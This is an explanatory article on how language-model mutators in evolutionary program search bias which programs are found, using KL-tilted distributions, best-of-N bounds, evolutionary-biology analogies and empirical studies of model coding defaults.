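# Implicit objectives in the proposals of language-model mutators

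## What is a language-model mutator, and what does it mean to retarget a search?

Evolutionary program search finds computer programs by variation and selection. A computer keeps a population of programs, writes altered versions of some of them, runs and scores the new versions, and chooses the next programs to alter mostly from those that scored well. Researchers have used this method for more than thirty years under the name genetic programming, usually with random edits. Since about 2022, they have also used large language models to write the altered versions.

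In such a search, the *evaluator* is the program that runs a candidate and returns a score, so it defines the explicit objective. The *mutator* turns an existing program into a new candidate, and it can be a language model or a classical random operator. People who use these systems generally expect that changing the evaluator will give the same system a new goal. But a language model has learned from human code and writes some programs far more readily than others. If this tendency shapes what the search returns whichever evaluator is used, it acts as an *implicit objective*, a ranking of candidates that influences the outcome although no evaluator defines it.

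FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, made the method widely known. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which evolves one short Python function at a time and found new constructions for an open problem in combinatorics. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) described a successor that evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and uses thousands of model samples, where FunSearch used millions. Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve followed (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

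### One cycle, with a bin-packing rule

In FunSearch's bin-packing experiment, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. Romera-Paredes and colleagues froze most of the program as a skeleton and let the search rewrite a single function. That function takes the new item's size, S, and the room left in each bin, R, and returns a priority for each bin. The skeleton then places the item in the bin with the highest priority. The search started from best fit, a standard rule that picks the fullest bin in which the item still fits. Written as a priority, best fit is S − R.

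Each cycle begins with the choice of parents. FunSearch divides its population into separate islands, picks an island at random, and draws two parents from it by score. Programs with identical scores on every test input form a cluster, and a cluster with score s is chosen with probability proportional to exp(s/T). Lowering the temperature T favors high-scoring clusters more strongly, and at a low temperature nearly all draws go to the best cluster.

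It then builds a prompt that shows the two parents as successive versions of the same function, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the header of a third version with no body. The language model writes the body, and that completion is the mutation, or strictly a crossover, since it draws on two parents. The model was Codey, a code model from Google's PaLM 2 family, with no extra training on the problem.

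Next the system runs the new function on a set of packing problems and discards it if it crashes, exceeds its time or memory limit, or returns invalid output. Otherwise, the system scores the function on each problem, combines the scores into an overall score, for instance the mean, and adds the function to the population on its parents' island, where a later cycle may pick it as a parent. FunSearch repeats this on the order of a million times.

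Suppose three open bins have 30, 45 and 62 units of room and an item of size 20 arrives. Best fit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 10, which perhaps no later item will fill. Several of the rules FunSearch found put an item in the tightest bin only when the fit is very close, and otherwise put it in a bin where the remaining space is more useful. Here such a rule might put the item in the bin with 62. On the largest of four standard benchmark sets, best fit used 4.94% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues reduced this excess to 2.47%. On simulated instances with 100,000 items, the excess fell from 3.79% to 0.03%.

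### The same cycle with a random edit

Classical genetic programming stores a program as a tree. The rule S − R has a minus sign at the root and two leaves, S and R. Subtree mutation picks a node at random, removes it and everything below it, and grows a random replacement from a list of operators and variables that the user supplies. If it picks the leaf R and grows R × R, the child is S − R × R.

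Replacing subtree mutation with a language model doesn't require changing the rest of the cycle. Novikov and colleagues give AlphaEvolve's loop in six lines of pseudocode: sample a parent, build a prompt, generate an edit, apply the edit, execute the child, and add it to the database. Subtree mutation would replace only the second, third and fourth lines. Genetic programming had also been applied to bin packing seventeen years before FunSearch, in Burke, Hyde and Kendall's *Evolving bin packing heuristics with genetic programming* (2006). Romera-Paredes and colleagues credit that work with rules that matched first fit, the policy of using the first bin with enough room.

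*Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) formalized the correspondence as an algorithm that keeps the evolutionary operators of genetic programming but implements them by prompting a language model. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) had earlier given the reason for this substitution. Code models learn partly from records of how programmers revise their work, so they "can approximate likely changes that humans would make", and such changes should succeed more often than random ones.

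The two cycles differ in their *proposal distribution*, the probability with which a mutator produces each possible candidate. We write it as q(y | x, c), where x is the parent program (or parents), c is the rest of the prompt, and y is the candidate. A random operator has no prompt, so its distribution is q(y | x).

For subtree mutation one can work q out on paper. Take a simple generator that returns a single variable half the time, and otherwise returns one of the four arithmetic operators applied to two variables, with all choices equally likely. The tree S − R has three nodes, so the mutation picks the leaf R with probability 1/3. It then grows R × R with probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/32. The two multiply to

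q(S − R × R | S − R) = 1/96.

The child S − R ÷ R has the same probability, but it is useless because R ÷ R is always 1, so the rule gives every bin the same priority. This operator is as likely to make a silly edit as a sensible one of the same shape.

For a language model, the probability of a candidate is a product over the tokens t₁, t₂, … (words, symbols and fragments of words) that make up its text:

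q(y | x, c) = p(t₁ | x, c) × p(t₂ | x, c, t₁) × p(t₃ | x, c, t₁, t₂) × …

A large neural network produces each factor. One can compute the product for any given program, but there is no short list of operators that shows what the model favors, so one has to draw samples and examine them. It would be surprising if the useless rule were as likely as a sensible one.

The rule S − R × R packs every item exactly where best fit, S − R, packs it, because R is positive and squaring it leaves the order of the bins unchanged. Any evaluator that scores only the packing would therefore give the two programs the same score, and FunSearch would put them in the same cluster. Within a cluster, FunSearch samples shorter programs more often, so S − R would become a parent more often than S − R × R. This preference for shorter programs comes from the database's sampling rule, not from the evaluator or the language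 model.

The language model may well add a bias of its own. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention a "natural bias" of such models toward code that resembles human code, and they list it among the reasons FunSearch favored symmetric solutions. They add, correctly, that traditional genetic programming lacks this bias, but classical operators have other built-in priors, as *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) points out.

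### Retargeting

To retarget a search is to give it a new goal by changing one small part and leaving the rest alone. A search is one kind of optimizing system, which Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines as a physical system that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations into a much smaller set of target configurations, even if it is disturbed along the way. One of his examples is a computer that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, which means repeatedly stepping downhill on an error function. If someone overwrites the current estimate halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.41421. A billiard table is not an optimizing system, because a nudge to one moving ball changes where the balls come to rest.

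Flint calls an optimizing system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target set while it remains an optimizing system. A robot that carries a vase to some spot is retargetable, because changing a few memory registers will make it carry the vase elsewhere. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not retargetable. A tree is an intermediate case, because making it grow toward a different leaf shape would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

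Program search fits this definition fairly well. The basin is the range of populations from which a run can start, and the target set consists of high-scoring programs. FunSearch also creates its own disturbance. Every four hours, it deletes all the programs on the worse half of its islands and restarts each of those islands from a single good program. How reliably a run reaches the target set depends on how that set is defined. Every bin-packing run beat the baseline, but only 4 of 140 runs found the record set of 512 vectors in the combinatorics problem. The bin-packing target is more fairly described as programs better than the known rule than as the best possible program.

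The evaluator is then the obvious part to change, because it is a short function, much smaller than the weights of a large network. Flint's definition requires the target set to change, but it does not require the altered part to determine the new target set by itself. A system could therefore meet the definition while something in the unaltered part still helped determine the target.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search*, John Wentworth proposes retargeting as a way to align AI. He assumes that a capable AI system contains a general-purpose search process that can take different goals, and that its internal concepts include something close to what its designers want. With good enough tools for reading neural networks, the designers would find both the search process and the concept, then make the concept the search's goal. Wentworth grants that they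 would still have to pick the right target, and that either assumption could be wrong.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments. He wrote that a model might compare ten plans or a million and take the best, but "most of the action is in which plans were generated in the first place", and redirecting the final choice would not necessarily help. Wentworth replied that the shortcuts a search relies on tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal, so many of them would carry over to a new goal. Another commenter doubted this and gave chess engines as a counterexample.

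The claim about language models came up in a later forum exchange, after OpenAI had released its o-series of reasoning models. Thane Ruthenis argued that such systems would use enormous amounts of computation to generate and prune many attempts, and that this kind of search would be "easily retargetable" because one could change a single compact element, either the prompt or the evaluator. Shah agreed about near-future systems but said this was nothing new, since a different prompt already retargets any chatbot. If systems stayed this easy to retarget up to superintelligence, he would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem, whereas he judges plans like Wentworth's on the assumption that it is one.

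Shah's earlier objection seems to apply more directly to program search than to the networks he had in mind. Generation and choice might be hard to tell apart in those networks, but FunSearch uses separate software for each, and its evaluator only ranks programs that the mutator has written. Even a million samples are a tiny portion of the possible programs, and the proposal distribution determines which portion. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, describe the model's training distribution as a constraint on this kind of search, and report that researchers still dispute how far such a search can reach genuinely new algorithmic ideas.

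In practice, users who change the goal change more than the evaluator. FunSearch moved from combinatorics to bin packing with the same pipeline and language model, but with a new skeleton, starting program and scoring function. AlphaEvolve's users can put equations, instructions and papers into the prompt. When Novikov and colleagues searched for faster matrix multiplication, their evaluator rounded the entries of each solution to whole or half numbers, and their prompt also asked for near-integer solutions in plain English. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months refining how they expressed their goals to the system. The forum claim about "the prompt, or the evaluator" is closer to this practice than the idea that users swap a single function, although even a long prompt is small compared with the model.

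Users don't need to change the mutator. In Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the choice of models that write the mutations is an optional setting with a default. Two users with unrelated goals can therefore draw candidates from the same network, each with their own evaluator and prompt. When a user changes the evaluator but keeps the mutator, what else carries over from the earlier search?

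## How can a proposal distribution act like an objective?

The proposal distribution affects which design a search returns. Suppose that, for a given parent program and prompt, a language model writes a conventional design A with probability 0.02 and an unusual design B with probability 0.00001. A design here means all the programs that work the same way, however they are worded. The search draws 1,000 candidates, scores them and keeps the best one.

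If the evaluator gives B the top score, the search can return B only if it is among the 1,000 candidates, which has a 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%, chance of happening. If the evaluator instead gives A the top score, the chance of success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, and the search fails about twice in a billion runs. Both evaluators rank the two designs correctly, but the search reliably finds the top-scoring design only when that design is A.

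A mutator that wrote each design with probability 0.0001 would find the better one 9.5% of the time under either evaluator. Averaged over the two evaluators, the biased mutator succeeds about half the time, more than five times as often, so the even-handed mutator isn't obviously preferable. A user with a conventional goal would do much better with the biased one.

Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding either design, but a 95% chance takes 149 draws for A and about 300,000 for B. A million draws from the same distribution would almost surely find B, but a design with probability one in a hundred million would then have only a 1% chance of being found, as B did before.

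### The tilted distribution

The size of the score gap made no difference in this example, because the search kept the best candidate outright. Many searches select more softly. In FunSearch, for instance, a weaker program can still become a parent. A simple model of soft selection multiplies each proposal probability by the exponential of the score:

p_β(y) = p(y) · exp(β f(y)) / Z

Here p(y) is short for q(y | x, c), with the parent x and the prompt c fixed. The evaluator gives candidate y the score f(y), β is the strength of selection, and the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The result is the *tilted distribution*, which equals the proposal distribution at β = 0 and shifts toward high scores as β grows.

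To sample from a distribution proportional to p·exp(βf), one can draw a very large pool of candidates from p and then pick one with weights exp(βf). FunSearch does this with β = 1/T, except that it applies the weights to clusters of programs with identical scores. The number of programs in a cluster doesn't affect its chance of being picked, which weakens the influence of p, although a cluster can't be picked until at least one of its programs has been sampled.

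The tilted distribution is also the exact solution of an optimization problem, and the problem makes the role of p easier to see. It requires a measure of how far a distribution r has moved from p. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y) · log( r(y) / p(y) )

The divergence of r from p is the logarithm of how many times more likely r makes an output than p does, averaged over the outputs of r. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If p produces each of two programs half the time and r always produces the first, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

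Now choose r to maximize the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from p:

J(r) = Σ r(y) f(y) − (1/β) · KL(r ‖ p)

To solve this, take the logarithm of the tilted distribution and rearrange it, which gives f(y) = (1/β) · [log p_β(y) − log p(y) + log Z]. Put this expression into J in place of f. The terms with log p cancel, and what remains is

J(r) = (1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(r ‖ p_β)

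The first term doesn't depend on r. The second is never positive and is zero only when r equals p_β, so the tilted distribution is the unique maximizer. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives this identity, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same maximizer using calculus.

The logarithm of the tilted distribution shows how p competes with the score:

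log p_β(y) = β f(y) + log p(y) − log Z

Since Z is the same for every candidate, selection favors the candidates with the highest sum of βf(y) and log p(y). Raising a candidate's score by 1/β has the same effect as making it e (about 2.7) times more likely to be proposed. Replacing the evaluator changes f but doesn't change log p. Whether a term like log p should be called an "objective" is disputed, but it ranks candidates, and the ranking affects the result.

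A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) rewrites the penalty term −KL(r ‖ p) as the entropy of r, a measure of its randomness, plus the average of log p over the outputs of r. Maximizing J therefore means maximizing the entropy of r plus the average of βf + log p over its outputs.

The same mathematics appears in the fine-tuning of language models, where f is a reward and p is the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that one can fold the penalty into the reward and call the result reward maximization, but they prefer to read p as a Bayesian prior, the exponentiated reward as evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. (Their β is the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β here.) On this reading, a user who swaps the evaluator changes the evidence but keeps the prior. Korbak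 and colleagues also show that without the penalty, all the probability goes to the output with the highest reward, or is shared among several if they tie. So p can influence the choice between a better and a worse candidate only because selection is limited.

If two programs have the same score, the ratio of their probabilities under p_β equals their ratio under p for every β. The bin-packing rules S − R and S − R × R pack every item identically, so in this model no amount of selection on packing would change how often one appears relative to the other. The mutator's preference also remains for features that the evaluator doesn't score, such as names, comments and layout, unless something else in the search removes it.

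A candidate with p(y) = 0 also stays at zero for every β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves the converse, that the penalized optimum gives some probability to everything the reference model could produce, and presents this as protection against collapse onto a few outputs. That is a weak guarantee for a search with a finite budget, because a candidate such as Design B can have nonzero probability and still never be sampled.

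For the two designs, log p differs by log(0.02 / 0.00001) = log 2,000, which is 7.6. Suppose their scores are 0.1 apart. When B has the higher score, tilting favors B only if 0.1 × β exceeds 7.6, so β has to exceed about 76. When A has the higher score, A is ahead at any β. The odds between the two designs come out as follows:

| Selection strength β | B scores 0.1 higher | A scores 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
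| 0 | 2,000 to 1 for A | 2,000 to 1 for A |
| 50 | 13 to 1 for A | 300,000 to 1 for A |
| 76 | about even | 4 million to 1 for A |
| 100 | 11 to 1 for B | 44 million to 1 for A |

With the even-handed mutator, the odds at β = 50 would be 148 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring design. The threshold of 76 depends on the units of the score. If the evaluator reported percentages instead of fractions, the same gap would be 10 and the threshold would be 0.76.

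### How far one round of selection can go

A search that keeps the best of N candidates has no β, but the number of draws still limits how far selection can shift the mutator's distribution. A candidate y can win only if the mutator writes it, and the probability that N draws include y is at most N × p(y), where p(y) is its probability in a single draw. Whatever the evaluator, selection can therefore make a candidate at most N times as likely as in a single draw. The KL divergence of the selected distribution from the mutator's is the average logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, so it can't exceed log N.

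Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a slightly tighter bound. If r is the distribution of the winner, then

KL(r ‖ p) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

Earlier papers had used the right-hand side as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues refute this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, for which the divergence never exceeds log 2 while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that N draws rarely repeat one, which is probably the usual case for the full text of a long program.

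For 1,000 draws the bound is 5.9 nats. To return a design with proposal probability p every time, a search has to move log(1/p) nats, which is 3.9 for A and 11.5 for B. One round of 1,000 draws therefore can't return B reliably with any evaluator, so a better scoring function or a wider score gap wouldn't help. More draws would help, but slowly, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. A million draws raise it only to 12.8 nats.

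### Why many rounds are different

Beirami and colleagues assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. An evolutionary search satisfies that assumption for one round at most. Once a new program survives, it becomes a parent and appears in later prompts, so the model's next proposals come from a different distribution.

This can help a great deal. Suppose B differs from the starting program by three changes, and the model makes each of them, in order, with probability 0.02. The chance of making all three in a row is 0.000008, about as small as the probability of B in the example. If only the finished design scores better, the search needs 125,000 three-step attempts on average. But if each intermediate version scores better than the last, selection keeps it, so the three steps take an average of 50 draws each, or 150 in total.

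The limits for single rounds also add up. If a search keeps one winner per round, ten rounds of 1,000 draws can shift the distribution of results by at most 59 nats from that of ten unselected mutations, by the chain rule for KL divergence. How much of that shift a search can achieve depends on the scores along the way. If B raises the score only when complete, the evaluator can't favor partial progress toward it, and later rounds only add more draws.

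Extra rounds also compound the mutator's biases, so a bias that is barely visible in one mutation can dominate a long lineage. Suppose the evaluator doesn't score an unusual feature, and the model replaces it with something more familiar in one rewrite out of ten. The probability that the feature survives 50 rewrites is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

When a search runs for many rounds, p in the tilted distribution can't be the one-step proposal distribution. The closest substitute is the distribution that a long *neutral chain* settles into. A neutral chain is a sequence of mutations in which every valid candidate is accepted, so only the mutator determines the chain's direction. Tilting this distribution by the score gives the right answer under some conditions, which are best known from evolutionary biology.

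### Free fitness and the arrival of the frequent

Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, drew an exact analogy between certain models of evolution and thermodynamics. In physics, free energy expresses the balance between energy and entropy. Their *free fitness* expresses the balance between natural selection and drift, the random changes that affect small populations most. *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* writes the resulting steady state, apart from a normalizing constant, as

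P(G) = P₀(G) · exp(2N · F(G))

where F(G) is the fitness of genotype G, N is now the size of the population, and P₀ is the distribution that mutation would produce without selection. This is the tilted distribution with 2N in place of β, and log P₀ again stands beside fitness as a second term.

Protein-DNA binding is a well-studied example. A few DNA sequences bind a given protein very well, and exponentially more bind it less well. *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation in an evolutionary model* explains that small populations don't optimize fitness because the number of mediocre sequences outweighs the advantage of the good ones. If 1,000 times as many sequences bind moderately as bind well, the natural log of that ratio is 6.9. This cancels a fitness advantage of about 0.035 in a population of 100, but only 0.00035 in a population of 10,000.

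Biologists kept the influence of mutation bias separate from fitness and gave it its own names. According to *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations*, Sella and Hirsh treated it as a "chemical potential", and another group called it mutational entropy.

The formula relies on demanding conditions. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* derives its version in the limit of rare mutations and assumes reversible mutation rates, meaning that, without selection, changes from one genotype to another are in the long run as frequent as changes back. A language model may not meet this condition. For example, a model would violate it if it tended to turn one program into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* also objects that Sella and Hirsh had no equally good justification for identifying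 population size with inverse temperature, the counterpart of β. The same caution applies to program search, where the strength of selection depends on settings such as FunSearch's T and can't be inferred from the number of stored programs.

A population also needs time to reach the steady state. *The Arrival of the Frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) studied populations that don't have enough time. It simulated the evolution of RNA, whose molecules are strings of four chemical letters that fold into shapes. Vastly more strings fold into some shapes than into others. The population started with one shape, and two other shapes, one common and one rare, were fitter. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was far fitter.

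The explanation is much the same as for the search that finds B 1% of the time. In Schaper and Louis's simulations, the typical waiting time for a new shape was roughly inversely proportional to how often mutation produced it. They estimate that waiting times in their RNA system span ten orders of magnitude. The rare shape's fitness had no detectable effect on whether the population discovered it, because selection can act only on shapes that have already appeared.

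They explicitly distinguish this from free fitness. At high mutation rates the rare shape appeared regularly, so free fitness could describe the balance between the two. At lower rates it seldom appeared, so there was no balance to describe. The two-design example contains both effects. The threshold of β = 76 applies when both designs are available and selection has to outweigh a difference in probability, whereas the 1% figure applies when B is usually missing. Program search probably resembles the second case more often. FunSearch's runs on the combinatorics problem seldom reached the record, which would be unexpected for a search at equilibrium.

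There is evidence for such a bias outside simulations. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* found that drawing RNA strings at random, without selection, predicts well how often different structures occur in nature. For strings of 100 letters, the most common and rarest structures differ in frequency by an estimated 50 orders of magnitude or more. Selection could still have acted in nature among the strings that share a structure. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extended the argument to biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins bred on a computer.

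The biological bias, however, arises because more RNA strings fold into the common shapes, and mutations change letters without regard to the resulting shape. A language model's bias comes from what it has learned, and a prompt can change it. Describing design B in the prompt may raise its probability by several orders of magnitude. The two-design example holds the prompt fixed, so it applies to users who change only the evaluator.

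### How post-training can sharpen the proposals

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which yields a base model, and then usually train it further on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model to predict their choices. They then tune the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. This is the earlier maximization problem with the base model as p. A mutator trained this way is therefore, at least ideally, already a tilted distribution before the program search begins.

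Post-training often reduces the variety of a model's output, sometimes to a handful of responses, an effect known as *mode collapse*. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to the raters. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this too, their preferences contain a *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar text that has nothing to do with its usefulness. Zhang and colleagues write the learned reward as

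r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log p_base(y) + ε

where r_true is the real usefulness of the response, p_base(y) is its probability under the base model, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. Here the log-probability is part of the reward itself, whereas in program search it enters through the sampling.

Let λ be the weight of the KL penalty in post-training. The tilted distribution is then proportional to p_base(y) · exp(r(y)/λ). The bias contributes the factor exp((α/λ) · log p_base(y)), which is just p_base(y) raised to the power α/λ. The noise is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels, and the result is

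p(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ · exp( r_true(y)/λ ),  with γ = 1 + α/λ

A positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases every ratio between base-model probabilities. Suppose the 2,000-to-1 ratio between A and B came from a base model, and raters considered the two designs equally useful. With γ = 1.5, post-training would raise the ratio to about 89,000 to 1, and the β at which selection favors B would rise from 76 to 114. As γ grows further, nearly all the probability among equally useful responses goes to the one with the highest base-model probability.

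To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness, the response that had the higher probability under a base model also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of being judged more helpful by 42 to 47%. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

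*Verbalized Sampling* also ran a broader check with five smaller base models and four preference datasets. The base model gave the preferred response the higher probability in roughly 52 to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because the check didn't control for quality, and good responses may simply be more probable. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset, so the pattern there isn't evidence about human raters.

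The HelpSteer result makes a positive α plausible, but it doesn't show how large γ is, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response and the regression used the average per token. If every response were 200 tokens long, an α of 0.57 per unit of average log-probability would be about 0.003 per unit of the total. With λ = 0.1, chosen for illustration, γ would then be 1.03, a slight sharpening, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives 6.7, a drastic one. Responses matched on correctness can also differ in other qualities. A familiar answer may be easier to follow, in which case some of the estimated bias is real usefulness.

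Mode collapse has other proposed explanations besides typicality bias. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports collapse with pass/fail rewards, a natural choice for code that can be tested. In all eight random starting models, the share of valid outputs approached 100% while the entropy fell toward zero. Those were toy models in which each token depends only on the previous one, but no human rater was involved, so typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. A code model trained on both human preferences and automatic tests may have been subject to all of these causes.

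Further training doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were more varied than the data they were supposed to match, and that fine-tuning on examples could raise or lower diversity to correct it, depending on the model and the dataset. But the paper acknowledges that a preference for conventional responses can survive even a perfect estimate of the raters' preferences, and that collecting more preference data doesn't remove it. The derivations therefore don't establish how concentrated a particular mutator's proposals are. Finding out requires letting the mutator rewrite programs without an evaluator choosing among them.

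## What code does a language-model mutator favor when nothing selects?

A single proposal can already reveal a preference. If a prompt leaves a choice open, such as which library to use, and a model makes the same choice in nearly every sample, the model puts most of its proposal probability on that choice before any evaluator has run.

### Default languages and libraries

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, measured such defaults in eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They selected 525 Python tasks whose descriptions don't mention the external libraries used in the benchmark's solutions. They collected three answers per task from each model, using a prompt that asked for an external library without naming one. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. NumPy, pandas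 and Matplotlib, which handle numerical computing, data tables and plotting, were the three most used libraries for every model. The benchmark's solutions to 305 of the tasks don't use NumPy, but the models used it in answers to 192 of those tasks.

An answer that uses NumPy where the reference solution doesn't may still be good. Twist and colleagues also compared established libraries with newer alternatives. Pandas appeared in 58% of tasks, while Polars, which does similar work and was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast, never appeared. Stars measure popularity with developers, so the comparison shows that the models were slow to pick up a rising library, not that their code was worse.

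The models' choices of programming language are harder to defend as sensible. When the prompt didn't specify a language, they used Python for 90 to 97% of ordinary benchmark tasks. Twist and colleagues then described five projects, including a low-latency trading platform, for which a faster compiled language would usually be better. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and the models never used Rust. When asked to rank languages for these projects, the same models ranked their most used language first in only 7 of the 40 cases, so a model's ranking is a poor guide to which language it will use.

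These experiments measured proposals made without a parent program, whereas in a search like FunSearch the parent programs already determine the programming language. Twist and colleagues mention early evidence that coding agents use more varied libraries when working in existing projects. Preferences among data structures and software architectures probably matter more for a mutator, but Twist and colleagues leave those to later work. They tested models that are now old, though they expect newer ones to have similar preferences unless training practices change.

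### Edits to existing programs

Research on *genetic improvement* comes closer to what a mutator does. It searches for edits that make existing software faster or fix its bugs, and normally uses random edits. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) added GPT-3.5 Turbo as a mutation operator and tried it on JCodec, a Java video library. They sampled 1,000 edits of each type without selection. Statement edits copy, delete, replace or swap existing statements, and insert edits add a break, continue or return. Every prompt for a model edit showed a block of code and asked for five different implementations. A medium prompt also named the project and gave formatting rules, and a detailed prompt added an example of a successful edit.

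| Operator | Patches | Unique patches | Passed all tests | Unique and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement edits | 967 | 896 | 91 | 80 |
| Insert edits | 860 | 785 | 166 | 161 |
| Model, medium prompt | 645 | 324 | 292 | 154 |
| Model, detailed prompt | 606 | 332 | 230 | 110 |

With the medium prompt, the model produced 76% more passing patches than insert edits did, but almost half of the model's were repeats. Insert edits produced slightly more unique passing patches, 161 to 154. By Brownlee and colleagues' own counts, either standard operator produced more than twice as many unique patches as the model did with either prompt, so their summary figure of over 50% more understates the difference. The counts also exclude patches that were syntactically equivalent to the original program, which apparently removed 355 of the model's 1,000 edits under the medium prompt, compared with 33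 statement edits.

In *Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger comparison, testing three models on five Java projects. With the simplest of three prompts, an average of 774 in 1,000 GPT-3.5 Turbo edits passed the tests, compared with 118 in 1,000 statement edits. Between 78 and 94% of the statement edits were unique. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share ranged from 3 to 79% depending on the prompt and the project, and was often below half. TinyDolphin, a much smaller model, produced far fewer repeated edits (74 to 100% were unique), but only 7% of its edits passed. For Mistral, 31% of edits passed and 56 to 100% were unique. These results are consistent with a trade-off between reliability and variety, but three models are too few to establish one.

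A high pass rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some model edits changed only comments, which can't make a test fail, and some returned the original code. However, the design may understate how varied the models' edits can be. Each request asked for five versions, and the software used the first one it could parse. If a model tends to write its most obvious version first, the other four would have been more varied.

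The models found useful edits despite the repetition. Both papers include short searches for faster code, with 100 evaluations for each of ten methods. In the 2023 experiment, a statement edit gave the largest speedup on JCodec (508 milliseconds, against 395 for the best model edit), but in the 2025 experiment, a model edit gave the largest speedup on each of the five projects.

### Neutral chains of 300 mutations

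We can't tell from repeats in single proposals where a long series of mutations leads. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran neutral chains of 300 accepted mutations and counted how many different programs each visited.

Their programs steer an agent around a grid and are written in a small Lisp-like language. The language has three control-flow operators, three Boolean operators, four sensor tests, three directions and four actions, one of which does nothing. For example, `IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)` turns the agent left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise moves it forward. To separate structure from detail, Gurkan and colleagues reduced each program to a *skeleton*, which keeps the control flow and replaces everything else with its type. The example's skeleton is `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`. It covers 192 programs, because there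 are four choices of test, three of direction and four for each of the two actions.

At each step the main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, received the current program, the rules of the language and a one-line instruction. If its output broke the rules, it received the error message and could try again up to five times before a second model took over. ChatGPT wrote 50 variants of the instruction "Produce a mutated program", and Gurkan and colleagues ran each variant from a small, a medium and a large starting program, for 150 chains in total. For comparison, they ran another 150 chains from the same three programs with classical subtree mutation. They limited the program trees in these comparison chains to a depth of four so that unlimited growth wouldn't inflate the count of unique programs.

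The classical chains visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons on average. Of the model's 150 chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons. In a chain with fewer than 20 skeletons, more than 93% of the steps land on structures the chain has already visited. Gurkan and colleagues report a median of about 10 skeletons, but the counts they list for individual chains have a median of 7.

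They call the effect of the starting program's size modest, which seems fair for skeletons, but their counts show a large effect on whole programs. Of the 50 chains from the large program, 35 visited at least 100 programs, compared with 9 of the 100 chains from the two smaller ones. One chain from the large program visited 224 programs with only 4 skeletons. A large program has many details to swap, so a chain can keep producing new text while its structure hardly changes.

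Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Others stayed among a few similar programs for dozens of steps, then jumped to a different group and got stuck again, so an attractor isn't always permanent. The chains also contained longer cycles. If chains went around these more often in one direction than in the other, that would break the reversibility condition that the free-fitness formula requires.

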